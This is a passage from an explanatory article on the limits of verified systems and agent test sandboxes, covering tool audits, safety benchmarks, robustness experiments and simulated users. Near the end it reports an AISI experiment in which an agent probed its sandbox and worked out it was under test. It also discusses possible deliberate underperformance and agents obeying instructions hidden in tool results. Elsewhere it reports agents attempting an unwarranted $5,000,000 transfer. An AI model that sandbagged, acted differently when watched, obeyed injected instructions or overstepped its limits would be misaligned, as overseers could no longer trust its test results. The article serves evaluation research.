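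*Falling through the KRACKs*, a 2017 essay on a cryptography blog, regards the 2005 proof as apparently correct. The trouble was that nobody seemed to have examined the handshake and the encryption together. Cremers and colleagues identify three simplifications in the 2005 model:

- It had no explicit properties of the encryption layer, so nothing in it could go wrong when a counter value repeated.
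- It included a sequence number for the group key, which protects broadcast messages, but none of the other counters.
- It treated each protocol as a straight line from the first message to the last and left out the transitions that lead back to an earlier step.

Any one of these was enough to hide the attack.

According to *Falling through the KRACKs*, the 2005 analysis allowed an attacker to tamper with messages and replay them, so the environment was quite general. The model left out an effect that a repeated message had inside the laptop. Similarly, a sandbox could deliver a payment confirmation twice. If its database stores only "refund issued: yes", the second confirmation changes nothing, and the test can't show whether the agent recorded the payment twice in its accounts.

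The first repairs relied on informal arguments. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, and IEEE, the organisation behind the standard, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens found attack variants that got past both, partly by using a power-saving mode that had seemed irrelevant to security.

Cremers and colleagues built the first model detailed enough to show the KRACK attack. It covers the handshake, the distribution of group keys, the power-saving mode and the encryption, for any number of devices and connections. The work took about 12 person-months. They added a rule that gives the attacker the key as soon as a counter value repeats, rather than assuming perfect cryptography. A repeated counter value does less damage than that in practice, so a proof under the rule also covers the milder consequences.

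The model is also more permissive about other uncertain details. The standard doesn't specify how a device queues outgoing messages, so the model gives each connection its own queue. Any attack on a device with a single queue would also be possible in the model. The final proof has about 70 intermediate and main statements, and checking it takes about two hours of computing.

The session key, the group keys and the handshake all meet their security requirements when the model includes two of the countermeasures that Vanhoef and Piessens suggested. The main one forbids a device to reset the counter of a key it is already using, and without it the model reproduces the attack.

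The new model also has gaps, which Cremers and colleagues list. In the model, a connection can't run two types of handshake at once, and a device keeps only its latest group key. They neither proved nor ruled out a related problem in which a device accepts old broadcast messages again. The model also describes the standard, not any particular product. Some Wi-Fi chips, for example, had a flaw called Kr00k that made them keep sending data after a device had disconnected. The standard doesn't allow this, so the proof remains valid, but it didn't protect the owners of those chips.

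### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

KRACK is one case, and people looked into it because something had gone wrong. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues searched for problems more systematically in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They spent more than eight months examining IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several machines. The developers of each system had proved its implementation correct, using software to check every step of the proof.

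A proof that a protocol implementation is correct relies on unverified parts, including the specification, the software that checks the proof and builds the program, and the shim layer. The shim layer is a small amount of code that connects the verified program to the operating system, for instance to send packets or write files. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in such unverified parts.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
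|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, communication | 5 | A duplicated packet overwrote new data with old data |
| Shim layer, disk operations | 3 | The server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Shim layer, resource limits | 3 | A machine that had fallen far behind caused another to run out of memory for nested function calls |
| Specification | 2 | A server that executed the same request twice would still have passed |
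| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the proof software had crashed |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Several bugs came from an assumption that was reasonable in the proof but didn't hold when the system ran. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but the developers ran it over UDP, a basic internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A single lost packet could stop a server from ever showing later updates. Adding the faults described above to the channel model would have exposed the mismatch.

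Other failures depended on quantities that the models didn't contain. If one of Verdi's machines went offline and missed about 200 requests, the catch-up message was too large for a buffer and crashed the machine. At about 2,500 missed requests, the message exceeded the maximum packet size and the sender stopped responding to clients. After the developers dealt with these problems, Fonseca and colleagues found that a backlog of more than 500,000 requests crashed the sender. The crash happened in a function generated from verified code, but the proof didn't rule it out because it had no variable for the memory the function used.

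A specification can be too weak without anyone noticing. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer discarded repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about this and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness didn't require each request to be executed exactly once. In Chapar, a client program was supposed to check that a photo existed but instead checked a condition that was always true at that point.

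In one of Verdi's disk bugs, a server that couldn't open its backup file after a restart continued with incomplete data, as if no backup existed. The actual cause could be a temporary error, such as too many open files. A refund agent makes the same mistake if it takes a lookup timeout to mean that nobody has issued a refund.

Fonseca and colleagues found bugs clustered at interfaces partly because of where they looked. They excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the proof software, and acknowledge that their results may underrepresent bugs elsewhere. But they searched specifically for protocol bugs and found none. They also examined a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users.

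The same reports suggest that a verified protocol solves only a small part of the problem. Verification was effective where developers applied it, but most of the 555 reported bugs were in other components, including 230 in the storage on individual machines and 160 in management tools.

Fonseca and colleagues also cite an earlier study that tested 11 compilers, the programs that translate source code into executable form. It found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in a formally verified compiler. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of teaching notes, adds that those 11 were in the unverified parts. According to the notes, verifying every component would expose mismatches between the system and the operating system, but the work would be enormous. It takes less work to place the verification boundary where the interface is narrow and the assumptions are simple.

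### Injecting faults at the interfaces

If a proof depends on assumptions about its surroundings, engineers can test those assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that sits between the program and the operating system and injects faults that the operating system's rules permit. It reorders and duplicates packets, interrupts disk writes halfway and returns errors from calls that normally succeed. Together with separate tests of the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the operating system, the tool detected every shim bug except a stack overflow.

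Fonseca and colleagues' full set of tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed the tools after finding the bugs, so this figure doesn't show how many unknown bugs the tools would catch. However, an independent study they cite, of 198 failures in five distributed systems, found that testing error-handling code could have detected many of the serious ones.

Developers can also run several machines inside one simulation and replace the network, disks and clock with controllable versions. If a single starting number determines every random choice, they can replay a failure exactly by reusing that number. This helps with errors that depend on rare timing, which are otherwise hard to reproduce. But the simulated disk fails only in ways its programmers thought of. To replay a refund agent's run, developers also have to record the language model's output or hold it constant.

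Fonseca and colleagues also tested the checks themselves. They ran the verification software on programs it should reject, which exposed the build tool's false reports of success. They also wrote a program that randomly disabled parts of IronFleet's code and reran the verification. If the altered version still passed, the specification might be missing a requirement. Disabling the protection against repeated requests without failing verification took between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on which function they started from.

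A team could test an agent sandbox's grader in the same way. It could remove the instruction to look for earlier refunds, or replace the agent with a script that always pays twice, and see whether the score drops. If it doesn't, the tests don't check for double refunds, no matter how many tests the original agent passed.

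## Audits and surveys of agent test environments

Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs in the thin layer of code that connects a verified program to the operating system. The tools in an agent sandbox form a similar layer. Each tool is a small program that stands in for a real service, and the benchmark's scores mean little unless the tool works as described.

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) checked 34 state-changing tools in four published benchmarks: τ²-bench; MedAgentBench, in which agents work with simulated health records; AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in tool results can hijack an agent; and MM-ToolSandbox, which is for agents that also process images. They confirmed seven tool defects and a weakness in how MedAgentBench grades its tasks.

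### From a tool's description to a contract

For each tool, a person or a language model reads the description and turns each statement about the tool's behavior into a formula that a program can check. These formulas form the tool's contract, which covers what must be true before a call, what the call must change, what it must leave unchanged and which arguments must affect the outcome. Each formula cites the text it comes from, if there is any.

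The telecom domain of τ²-bench has a tool that adds mobile data to a customer's line and bills for it. According to its description, the line's status must be "Active". The contract expresses this requirement as a formula that is true only for active lines. If the formula is false, the tool must return an error and change nothing.

The checker sets up a fresh database and looks for a customer's line that violates the condition. It finds a suspended line, records the state of the database, requests 40 GB through the tool and records the state again. The tool should reject the request, but it raises the line's added data from 0 to 40 GB, creates an $80 draft bill and returns a success message. The check on the line's status is in the source code only as a comment, so it never runs.

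Bellibatlu and colleagues sort defects into six classes.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool returns a success message without making the promised change | A clinical tool never writes to the health record |
| Unenforced precondition | The tool acts although a stated condition doesn't hold | The telecom tool adds data to a suspended line |
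| Ignored argument | An argument that should matter has no effect on the state | A car rental tool doesn't store the end time |
| Partial effect | The tool makes only some of the promised changes | An airline tool cancels a booking but doesn't free the seats |
| Invariant break | Permitted calls lead to a state that should never occur | None found |
| Reset leak | Data from one run survive into the next | None found |

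Every sandbox simplifies the real system, so the auditors accept a simplification if it is documented where the agent can read it. A note in the source code isn't enough. For example, the airline tool writes "Seats release not implemented!!!" to a log that no agent sees, so the failure to release seats is still a defect.

The audit compares a tool with its description, not with the service it replaces. The refund sandbox could meet every contract and still have no field for a colleague's edit, because no tool description mentions colleagues. Such an audit can find faults in what a sandbox is supposed to model, but finding variables it leaves out requires comparing it with the live system.

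### Health records that never change

When an agent in MedAgentBench tries to add something to a patient's record, the harness checks that the request is well formed and returns the message "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but no code in the benchmark performs the write. The MedAgentBench paper describes this deliberate simplification, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. An agent that looked up the record to confirm its work would not find the addition, and might reasonably send the request again.

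The graders don't check for the change either. Of the benchmark's 300 tasks, 150 involve a write. For 60 of those, the grader uses only the conversation log. For the other 90, it also reads the stored records, but still judges the write from the log.

The published success rates on write tasks range from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models. They measure whether a model sent the expected request, a useful skill for a clinical agent. They don't measure whether the agent would notice a failed write, because every write in this benchmark fails but returns a success message.

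### Faults that the reference solutions never reach

A faulty tool distorts a score only if an agent triggers the fault. In telecom, the missing check could affect scores in 1,135 of the 2,285 generated tasks, because in those tasks the grader reads data that the fault can affect. Barres and colleagues selected their 114 tasks from the full 2,285.

Each task comes with a reference solution, a sequence of tool calls that solves it. The solutions to 1,120 telecom tasks use the data tool, but never on a suspended line. Seven airline solutions cancel a booking, but none cancels one made earlier in the same run, which is necessary to reach the seat fault. So none of them reaches either of the two confirmed τ²-bench defects, and a developer who checked the benchmark by running all the reference solutions would see nothing wrong.

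Bellibatlu and colleagues then built sequences that do reach the telecom fault. They altered the 1,120 reference solutions to suspend the line just before adding the data and resume service just after. All 1,120 altered solutions passed with the faulty tool, and all failed with a repaired tool that refuses the purchase. On these sequences, the grader rewards a purchase that the tool's description forbids. The experiment doesn't show how often real agents follow such sequences, because the auditors had no recordings of agents.

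The checker also couldn't test much of τ²-bench. The benchmark's contracts produced 180 clause results, and 96 (53%) were "untestable" because no test call reached a state in which the checker could evaluate the clause. For example, the checker can't construct the list of flights that a rebooking tool needs, so the tool crashes before it reaches the code that changes the booking. A better generator of test calls could reach more of these states. The untestable share was lower in the first seven AgentDojo contracts (11 of 60) and in MM-ToolSandbox (4 of 27).

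### How much the checker misses

The seven defects can't be used to estimate a defect rate for agent benchmarks, because the auditors included τ²-bench and MedAgentBench for defects they already knew about. They extended the audit to every state-changing tool only in AgentDojo. At least 5 of its 25 such tools differ from their descriptions. Another 17 passed, and a bug in the checker left the remaining three untested.

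The figure is a lower bound because the checker misses most faults. The auditors planted 51 faults in real tools. The checker caught 11 and missed 33, and the other seven attempts ended in errors or an untestable result. In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract had a clause covering the fault, but no test call revealed a difference in behaviour. Some of those planted faults may have had no effect. In a small artificial domain, random code changes altered a tool's behaviour in 229 cases, and the checker missed 225 of them.

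False alarms were rarer. All 25 warnings about planted faults were correct, but the checker also flagged two of five harmless cases that the auditors had designed to look like defects. In one, the test call set a passenger's baggage count to the number already stored, so a tool that correctly changed nothing looked like one that ignored its argument.

An early version of the checker silently skipped 17 of the 19 τ²-bench contracts. The auditors fixed this before recording any results.

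Most of the original findings came from reading the source code manually, and the checker mainly confirmed them. The checker's one new finding came from a set of 12 AgentDojo tools chosen before their audit began. According to a calendar tool's description, a cancelled event will "no longer appear in the calendar", but the tool only marks the event as cancelled, and the calendar's search tools still return it.

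### What a final-state check can't see

A grader that looks only at the final database can miss more than harm done along the way.

A test environment may have no field to record a tool's effect. In AgentDojo, the tool that invites someone to a Slack workspace is described as sending an invitation to a given email address, but it never uses the address, and the environment has no field for sent invitations. An agent that gives the wrong address, which on a live system would send the invitation to a stranger, therefore leaves the same state as one that gives the right address.

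A test can miss a fault in a tool when the reference state contains the same fault. In the airline domain of τ²-bench, the cancellation tool doesn't free the seats. The benchmark compares the database after the agent's run with the database after a reference run that uses the same tool, so the two match and the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

Some tasks should leave the database unchanged, such as a refund request from a customer who isn't entitled to one. An agent that never answers also leaves it unchanged. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an example from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a 2025 guide to building agent benchmarks, which reports that the original τ-bench counted empty responses as successes.

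An agent can attempt an action it should have refused and fail only by luck. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether agents know when not to act. Three models wrongly tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. The balance did not change, so a check of the final state would have found nothing. Liu and colleagues caught the attempts because they grade agents using the log of tool calls and a language model's judgement of the agent's final reply.

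MedAgentBench's logs show successful requests, but its database doesn't change. A grader for the refund agent would need the log to detect attempts that failed only by luck, and the stored records to detect requests that were logged as successful but changed nothing. To check emails, the builder would also have to add an outbox to the schema.

### Environments that change only through the agent

AgentAbstain is broad for an agent benchmark, with 42 environments, 541 tools and 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act in one task and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. The two tasks differ by one change to the instructions, the tools or the stored data. An agent that always acts or always refuses fails every pair. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

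Liu and colleagues acknowledge that all 42 environments are static. During a run, data change only when the agent calls a tool, and every problem is in place before the run begins. The tools are deterministic, so the same call in the same state always returns the same result. They point out that on live systems, other users, scheduled jobs and external services change data while the agent works, so a decision that was right at the start can become wrong before the agent finishes.

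These environments change only when the agent acts, so a refund agent that looks for earlier refunds only at the start would do as well in them as one that checks again just before paying. Adding environments wouldn't change this, because the program that generates them builds the same assumption into each one. The researchers suggest environments that change independently of the agent as future work.

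Each of these environments has between 3 and 29 tools, and a task uses at most four environments, whereas production systems may connect an agent to dozens of services with hundreds of functions. In the main experiment, each model attempted each task once, so scores are uncertain by about 5.5 percentage points in either direction. When two models repeated the tasks three times, their overall scores moved by about three points or less, but the results of individual tasks flipped. A difference of a few points between two models therefore doesn't establish which is better.

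### A survey of 40 safety benchmarks

AgentAbstain's static world is not unusual. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. It classifies 34 as sandboxed, meaning that agents call real or structured tools in an isolated environment. Four are containerised, with real tools such as a command line running inside a container. One uses live websites, and another uses a language model to write the tool results.

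The boundaries between the categories are blurry. The survey lists AgentDojo as containerised in one table and as a tool-use simulation in another. AgentDojo's tools are functions that read and change a stored state, much like those of τ²-bench, so there may be fewer than five realistic environments.

Restricted settings also limit what the other 35 can measure. In 26 of the 40 benchmarks, the agent has a fixed, bounded set of tools. In 24, the score covers only unsafe behaviour, not usefulness, so an agent that refuses everything can look perfectly safe.

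No benchmark in the survey is devoted to robustness, although seven address it in part. Li and colleagues use "robustness" to mean whether an agent behaves consistently when someone rewords a request, whether early errors grow over a long task, and whether the agent acts on information it has made up. A benchmark that tests one wording per situation assumes that the agent would behave the same way under other wordings. The survey recommends at least five paraphrases of each test case.

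The survey also found no benchmark that tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when the harness shortens a long conversation, although it cites a real incident of this kind. No one has checked the benchmark results against records of incidents in deployment, so it is unknown whether agents with better safety scores cause fewer accidents.

### Four benchmarks, four rankings

If safety benchmarks measured one common quality, they should rank models in a similar order. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test agents with instructions hidden in tool results, and ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target.

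Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings. It is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10 with a p-value of 0.94, meaning that unrelated rankings would show at least this much agreement 94% of the time. Grok 4.20, for example, was the least safe model on AgentHarm, with a score of 74%, but had the lowest attack success rate on AgentDojo, at 40%.

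This is good evidence against using any one of these scores as a general safety rating. It is weaker evidence that the benchmarks are unreliable, because an agent can refuse harmful requests and still follow hidden instructions. InjecAgent also adds almost nothing to the comparison, because ten of the 11 models scored 0% on it and the other scored 2%, or one case out of 50.

AgentDojo and InjecAgent test the same risk, but their results differ so much that the scoring is worth checking. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had an attack success rate of 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues explain the 100% by saying that highly capable agents follow every instruction, including hidden ones. They point out that four of AgentDojo's five sets of tasks rank the models similarly. That rules out a quirk in one set, but an error that affected all the sets alike, such as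 reading the security score backwards, would also produce similar rankings.

### Does greater realism reveal more unsafe behaviour?

Li and colleagues also claim that tests in more realistic environments find more unsafe behaviour. Their main example is OpenAgentSafety, which runs real tools in containers. Even with harmless prompts, agents there acted unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks where they had the opportunity. They contrast this with a 23.9% failure rate from ToolEmu, where a language model writes the tool results.

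The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism, because the two benchmarks also have different tasks, agents and graders. OpenAgentSafety gives its agents a command line and a web browser, which offer more ways to do damage. Also, the 23.9% is the figure for the safest agent tested with ToolEmu, while 50% to 86% is a range.

The claim is still plausible, because an agent can look safe in a simple environment if it has no means of causing harm or isn't competent enough to finish a harmful task. But a crude environment can also create failures, as the refund sandbox's payment stub did, so the direction of the error may differ from task to task. To measure it, researchers would have to give the same agent the same tasks, with the same grader, in two environments.

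### The case for matched conditions

Keeping a test environment fixed makes it easier to compare agents, even though the real world changes. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares a benchmark to a wind tunnel, where engineers test two wing shapes in the same airflow on the same mounting. The measurements are useful because the conditions match, but they don't guarantee how either wing will perform in untested conditions.

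A comparison of two language models needs the same harness, tools, data, grader and budget for both. If each model searches the live web for an answer and only one finds it, that model may be better, or a page may have gone offline between the two runs. BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for web research, avoids this problem by replacing the live web with a fixed collection of documents.

Zhu and colleagues limit what can be concluded from comparing models' scores. If one model scores 62 and another 58 in the same set-up, the first did better in that set-up. If each model ran in a harness tuned for it, the scores compare two complete systems and don't show which model is better. Neither result shows that the ranking would hold under other conditions.

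On this view, the missing colleague in the refund sandbox doesn't invalidate a comparison, since no model has access to one. A faulty tool is a bigger problem because it can help one model and not another. Suppose the faulty telecom tool lets one model add data to a suspended line, while another model follows the tool's description and declines. If the grader checks only for the added data, the first model passes and the second fails, although both faced the same conditions. Zhu and colleagues accept that matched conditions are not enough and treat the validity of the tasks and the grader as separate requirements.

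If a shop wants to know which model will issue fewer double refunds, it has to test conditions that the sandbox leaves out. Zhu and colleagues would call this a robustness evaluation, which keeps the agent the same and varies the conditions over a list declared in advance. That list could include a coworker's edit, a delayed confirmation, or a closed account.

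## Experiments that change the environment and keep the agent

A shop that wants to find out whether a delayed confirmation leads to more double refunds has to run the same model in the same harness with and without the delay and change nothing else. Several research groups published experiments of this kind in 2026. Many of the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may react less strongly to such changes.

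### One question in five wordings

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, gave six open models questions from five subjects, along with tools that could help answer them, and phrased the instructions in five ways. The tools worked from a fixed copy of each question's data, so the same call returned the same report regardless of how the instructions were worded.

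In one test, Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, had to give the number of heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) in a molecule. Under four wordings of the question, it called the atom-counting tool and answered correctly. Under the fifth, which put the molecule before the question, it counted the atoms itself, used up its token budget without calling the tool and got the answer wrong. When the researchers included the tool's report in the prompt, the model answered correctly under all five wordings, so it could use the information, but whether it called the tool depended on the wording.

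The researchers measured how much the accuracy gap between two models changes with the wording. If one model leads by 10 points under one wording and trails by 7 under another, the spread is 17 points. For molecules, the median spread was 17 points when the models had tools and 2 points when the prompt already contained the tool's report.

A model's accuracy under a given wording is

accuracy = a₀ + c × (a₁ − a₀),

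where c is the share of questions on which it calls a tool, a₁ is its accuracy on those questions and a₀ is its accuracy on the rest. Suppose a model is always right after a call and right 45% of the time without one. If a new wording lowers its call rate from 95% to 60%, its accuracy falls from 97% to 78%. Changes in call rates accounted for about 94% of the variation in the gaps for molecules. For questions about financial tables, where the tools return figures that the model still has to combine, they accounted for only 6%.

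The effect also depends on the harness. In the main experiment, the models wrote their tool calls as plain text. When the researchers used the models' own structured calling format, or a second description of the tools, they no longer detected that tools widened the spread for molecules. Random sampling doesn't explain the results, because the models always chose the most likely next token, and the spread changed by less than 4 points in repeat runs.

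A refund agent could fail in the same way if a customer's phrasing leads it to answer from the conversation without looking up earlier refunds. The agent would pass a test that used different phrasing.

### New names for the same tools

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed only the names of the actions in 16 test environments, using synonyms in one version and meaningless symbols in the other. The tasks and underlying programs stayed the same, and the agent could still read a full description of what each action did.

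Developers often build agents, such as AgentLM-14B, by fine-tuning a small model on recordings of a stronger model working in a particular environment. The researchers wanted to know whether these agents understand their tools or have memorised an interface.

| Agent and environment | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, online shop | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5 mini, online shop | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
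| AgentLM-14B, online shop | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning, household game | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning, household game | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |

Gu and colleagues found that fine-tuned agents may keep calling actions by their old names after the actions are renamed. In the shop, AgentLM-14B had the highest score with the original names and nearly the lowest with the new ones. In the household game, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score by 5 points with the original names but lowered it with the new ones.

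Models without such training mostly handled the new names, and some scored higher with them. One exception was GPT-5 mini, whose performance collapsed with symbols in the shop. A developer who uses a commercial model usually doesn't know which interfaces it was trained on, and so can't predict whether it will handle a renamed tool.

### A different set of tools

Changing the available tools can change whether the agent acts. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-8B received requests to either write or review something. The available tool could either write a file or submit a review. Each combination of request and tool had 100 requests.

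| Request | Calls with the file-writing tool | Calls with the review tool |
|---|---|---|
| Write | 100% | 34% |
| Review | 4% | 100% |

Much of this is sensible, since a model asked for a review has little reason to write a file. The figures also count only whether the model made a call, not whether the call was right. But they show that results from a test with one tool list are weak evidence of how the model will behave with another. If a shop adds a tool for issuing store credit, its agent may issue credit in response to requests it used to answer with an explanation. The shop therefore has to rerun its old tests as well as write new ones for the tool.

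Removing part of the tool loop can also make little difference. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) examines two agents that answer questions about images, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme. The researchers kept only the agent's tool-call message in one condition and only the result the tool returned in another. Neither agent did consistently better on the benchmarks with the complete loop.

The two agents depended on different parts of the tool loop, however. Thyme's pattern of right and wrong answers stayed closest to the original when the agent kept the tool results, while DeepEyesV2 relied more on the format of the calls. Both agents only answer questions. A refund agent needs the complete loop because it can't send money without its payment tool.

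### Timeouts, rate limits and partial replies

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A program between the agent and its tools injected faults into roughly 15% to 20% of calls. Some runs had only one type of fault, such as rate limits, where a service refuses further requests for a while.

| Injected faults | Runs passed, out of 80 |
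|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 |
| Partial replies only | 78 |
| A mixture | 77 |
| Rate limits only | 75 |

Gupta concludes that rate limits are the most harmful, but the best and worst rows differ by only four runs. If timeouts and rate limits were equally harmful, their six failures would still split at least this unevenly about one time in five. The table is better evidence that the agents usually recovered from each type of fault.

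The paper also reports that faults lowered success by 7.5 points for one agent design and 10 points for another. It gives the same drops elsewhere for reworded tasks, so one pair of figures may be mislabeled. The mixed-fault runs passed 96.3% of the time, close to the 96.9% reported for the original task wordings, which also doesn't fit a large effect of faults.

These injected timeouts are also easier to handle than the ones that cause double refunds. The injector returns an error message without running the tool, so the agent can always retry safely. To test a case where a payment succeeds but the reply is lost, the injector would have to run the payment tool and then hide the reply.

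### Noise, hidden information and sudden changes

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) built a game in which an agent explores a grid, collects three keys and leaves through a door. The agent sees only the 25 cells around it. They could disguise some cells, hide the contents of others until the agent paid to measure them, let hazards spread, or move the agent to another place every so many steps. They tested four models, varying one of these disturbances at a time with all others switched off.

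Agents sometimes won more games when the environment was disturbed more. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the program moved it every ten steps, but did worse at some lower frequencies. Moderate noise seemed to help GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that being moved suddenly may let an agent explore without extra effort, and that hidden cells may prompt some models to investigate more carefully.

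Chance is another explanation, because each data point rests on only five games. An agent that wins half its games in the long run has a 37.5% chance of winning either at most one or at least four of any five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the win rate from 50% to 30%, the researchers would need about 93 games at each setting.

The main experiment was larger, with 50 games for each model and grid size, but all the disturbances were on at once. GPT-5.2 won 48% of games on the smallest grid and 26% on the largest. These results are more reliable, but they can't be traced to a single disturbance.

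The game also writes some changes in the environment to a log that the agent reads at each step, whereas the refund agent learns of a colleague's edit to the shop's database only if it reads the record again.

### People in place of simulated customers

In the original τ-bench, the agent's score depends on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the customer model. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and in 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

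They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty. Difficulty was based on the agent's success rate over five earlier runs with a simulated customer, which averaged 50% across the 18 tasks by design. With American participants, the average was 45%, but the results at individual levels differed more. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded 31% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, its success rate with people was 39%.

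Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from how those tasks were selected. If an agent failed a task five times partly through bad luck, it would probably do better in any new set of runs, including another set with simulated customers. A second round of simulations would show how much of the gap is due to people.

This problem doesn't affect the comparison between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between countries among younger participants.

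The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and about 25% of those with people. People more often caused the failure themselves, for example by misunderstanding something or following only some of the instructions. A developer who sees only simulated conversations may therefore fix the agent's execution errors and never learn that it handles confused customers badly.

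*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports a larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%. Simulated customers tend to stay polite and provide all the details at once. Of the messages people sent, 29% were short, compared with 1% of those from the GPT-4o simulator.

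Better instructions didn't easily solve the problem. When the researchers told a GPT-5 mini simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four models fine-tuned to imitate people erred in the other direction, and the agent was less successful with them than with real people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the role-playing instructions.

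Participants also often disagreed with the grader. They considered 71% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and a third of those it marked as passes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. A participant might overlook a wrong database entry, so the disagreement doesn't show who was right. In both studies, people played customers from a script and had no money of their own at stake, which may have made them more patient than real customers.

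### Stored pages and the live web

In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared live web access with stored pages in the same harness. They built the stored version from the benchmarks' official reference pages and checked its contents by hand.

| Model and type of task | Live web | Stored pages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, web search | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, web search | 71.0% | 78.5% |
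| Llama 3.1 70B, research | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, research | 30.6% | 68.3% |

All four models did better with stored pages than on the live web. On the live web, some pages had disappeared, some sites returned empty or garbled text to automated visitors, and advertising in some results used up the model's token budget. But the stored collection was smaller and contained the pages that the benchmark's creators considered relevant, so Zhu and colleagues warn against attributing the gap to changes in the web. Testing the models on a stored copy of the same messy search results would help separate these causes.

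The gaps between models also changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash led Qwen3-30B by 46.5 points on the live web but by 19.5 with stored pages. GPT-4o mini's lead over Llama 3.1 70B grew from about 4 points to 35. Stored pages make a comparison repeatable, but a model's lead on them may not be the same size on live services.

The harness also affects the score. Llama 3.1 70B scored 80.8% in the research benchmark's original implementation and 26.3% in the new harness with live access.

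### Agents that recognise a test

A flight computer that receives the same signals from the same starting state should respond the same way on a test bench as in flight, so engineers normally don't have to ask whether detecting a test changes its behavior. A programmer could write code to detect a test, but a reviewer could look for that code. A language model can infer that it is being tested from ordinary text, such as a customer called "Test User" or a database with only four customers.

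*What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Staff put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox with restricted network access and told it to find out where and why it was running. The agent identified AISI, inferred a staff member's full name, pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research, and concluded that it was in a test environment. After each round, staff tried to remove the clues, but the agent found other ways to get the same information.

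The staff had asked the agent to investigate, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent with an ordinary task would notice the test. It also didn't measure whether recognising the test changed the agent's behaviour. AISI is concerned that an agent might deliberately perform badly to appear less capable, and describes this as an active area of research. Removing more details may not stop an agent from recognising a test, because an unusually empty environment can also suggest one.

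A sandbox differs from a live system in many ways, so it is hard to tell whether an agent behaves differently because it recognises the tests. If an agent issues more double refunds in the live shop than in tests, it may have been more careful in the tests because it recognised them. The shop's different customers, messier tool results and colleagues who edit records may also explain the gap. The experiments with wording and simulated customers show that such differences can change results even when the agent's beliefs about being tested stay the same.

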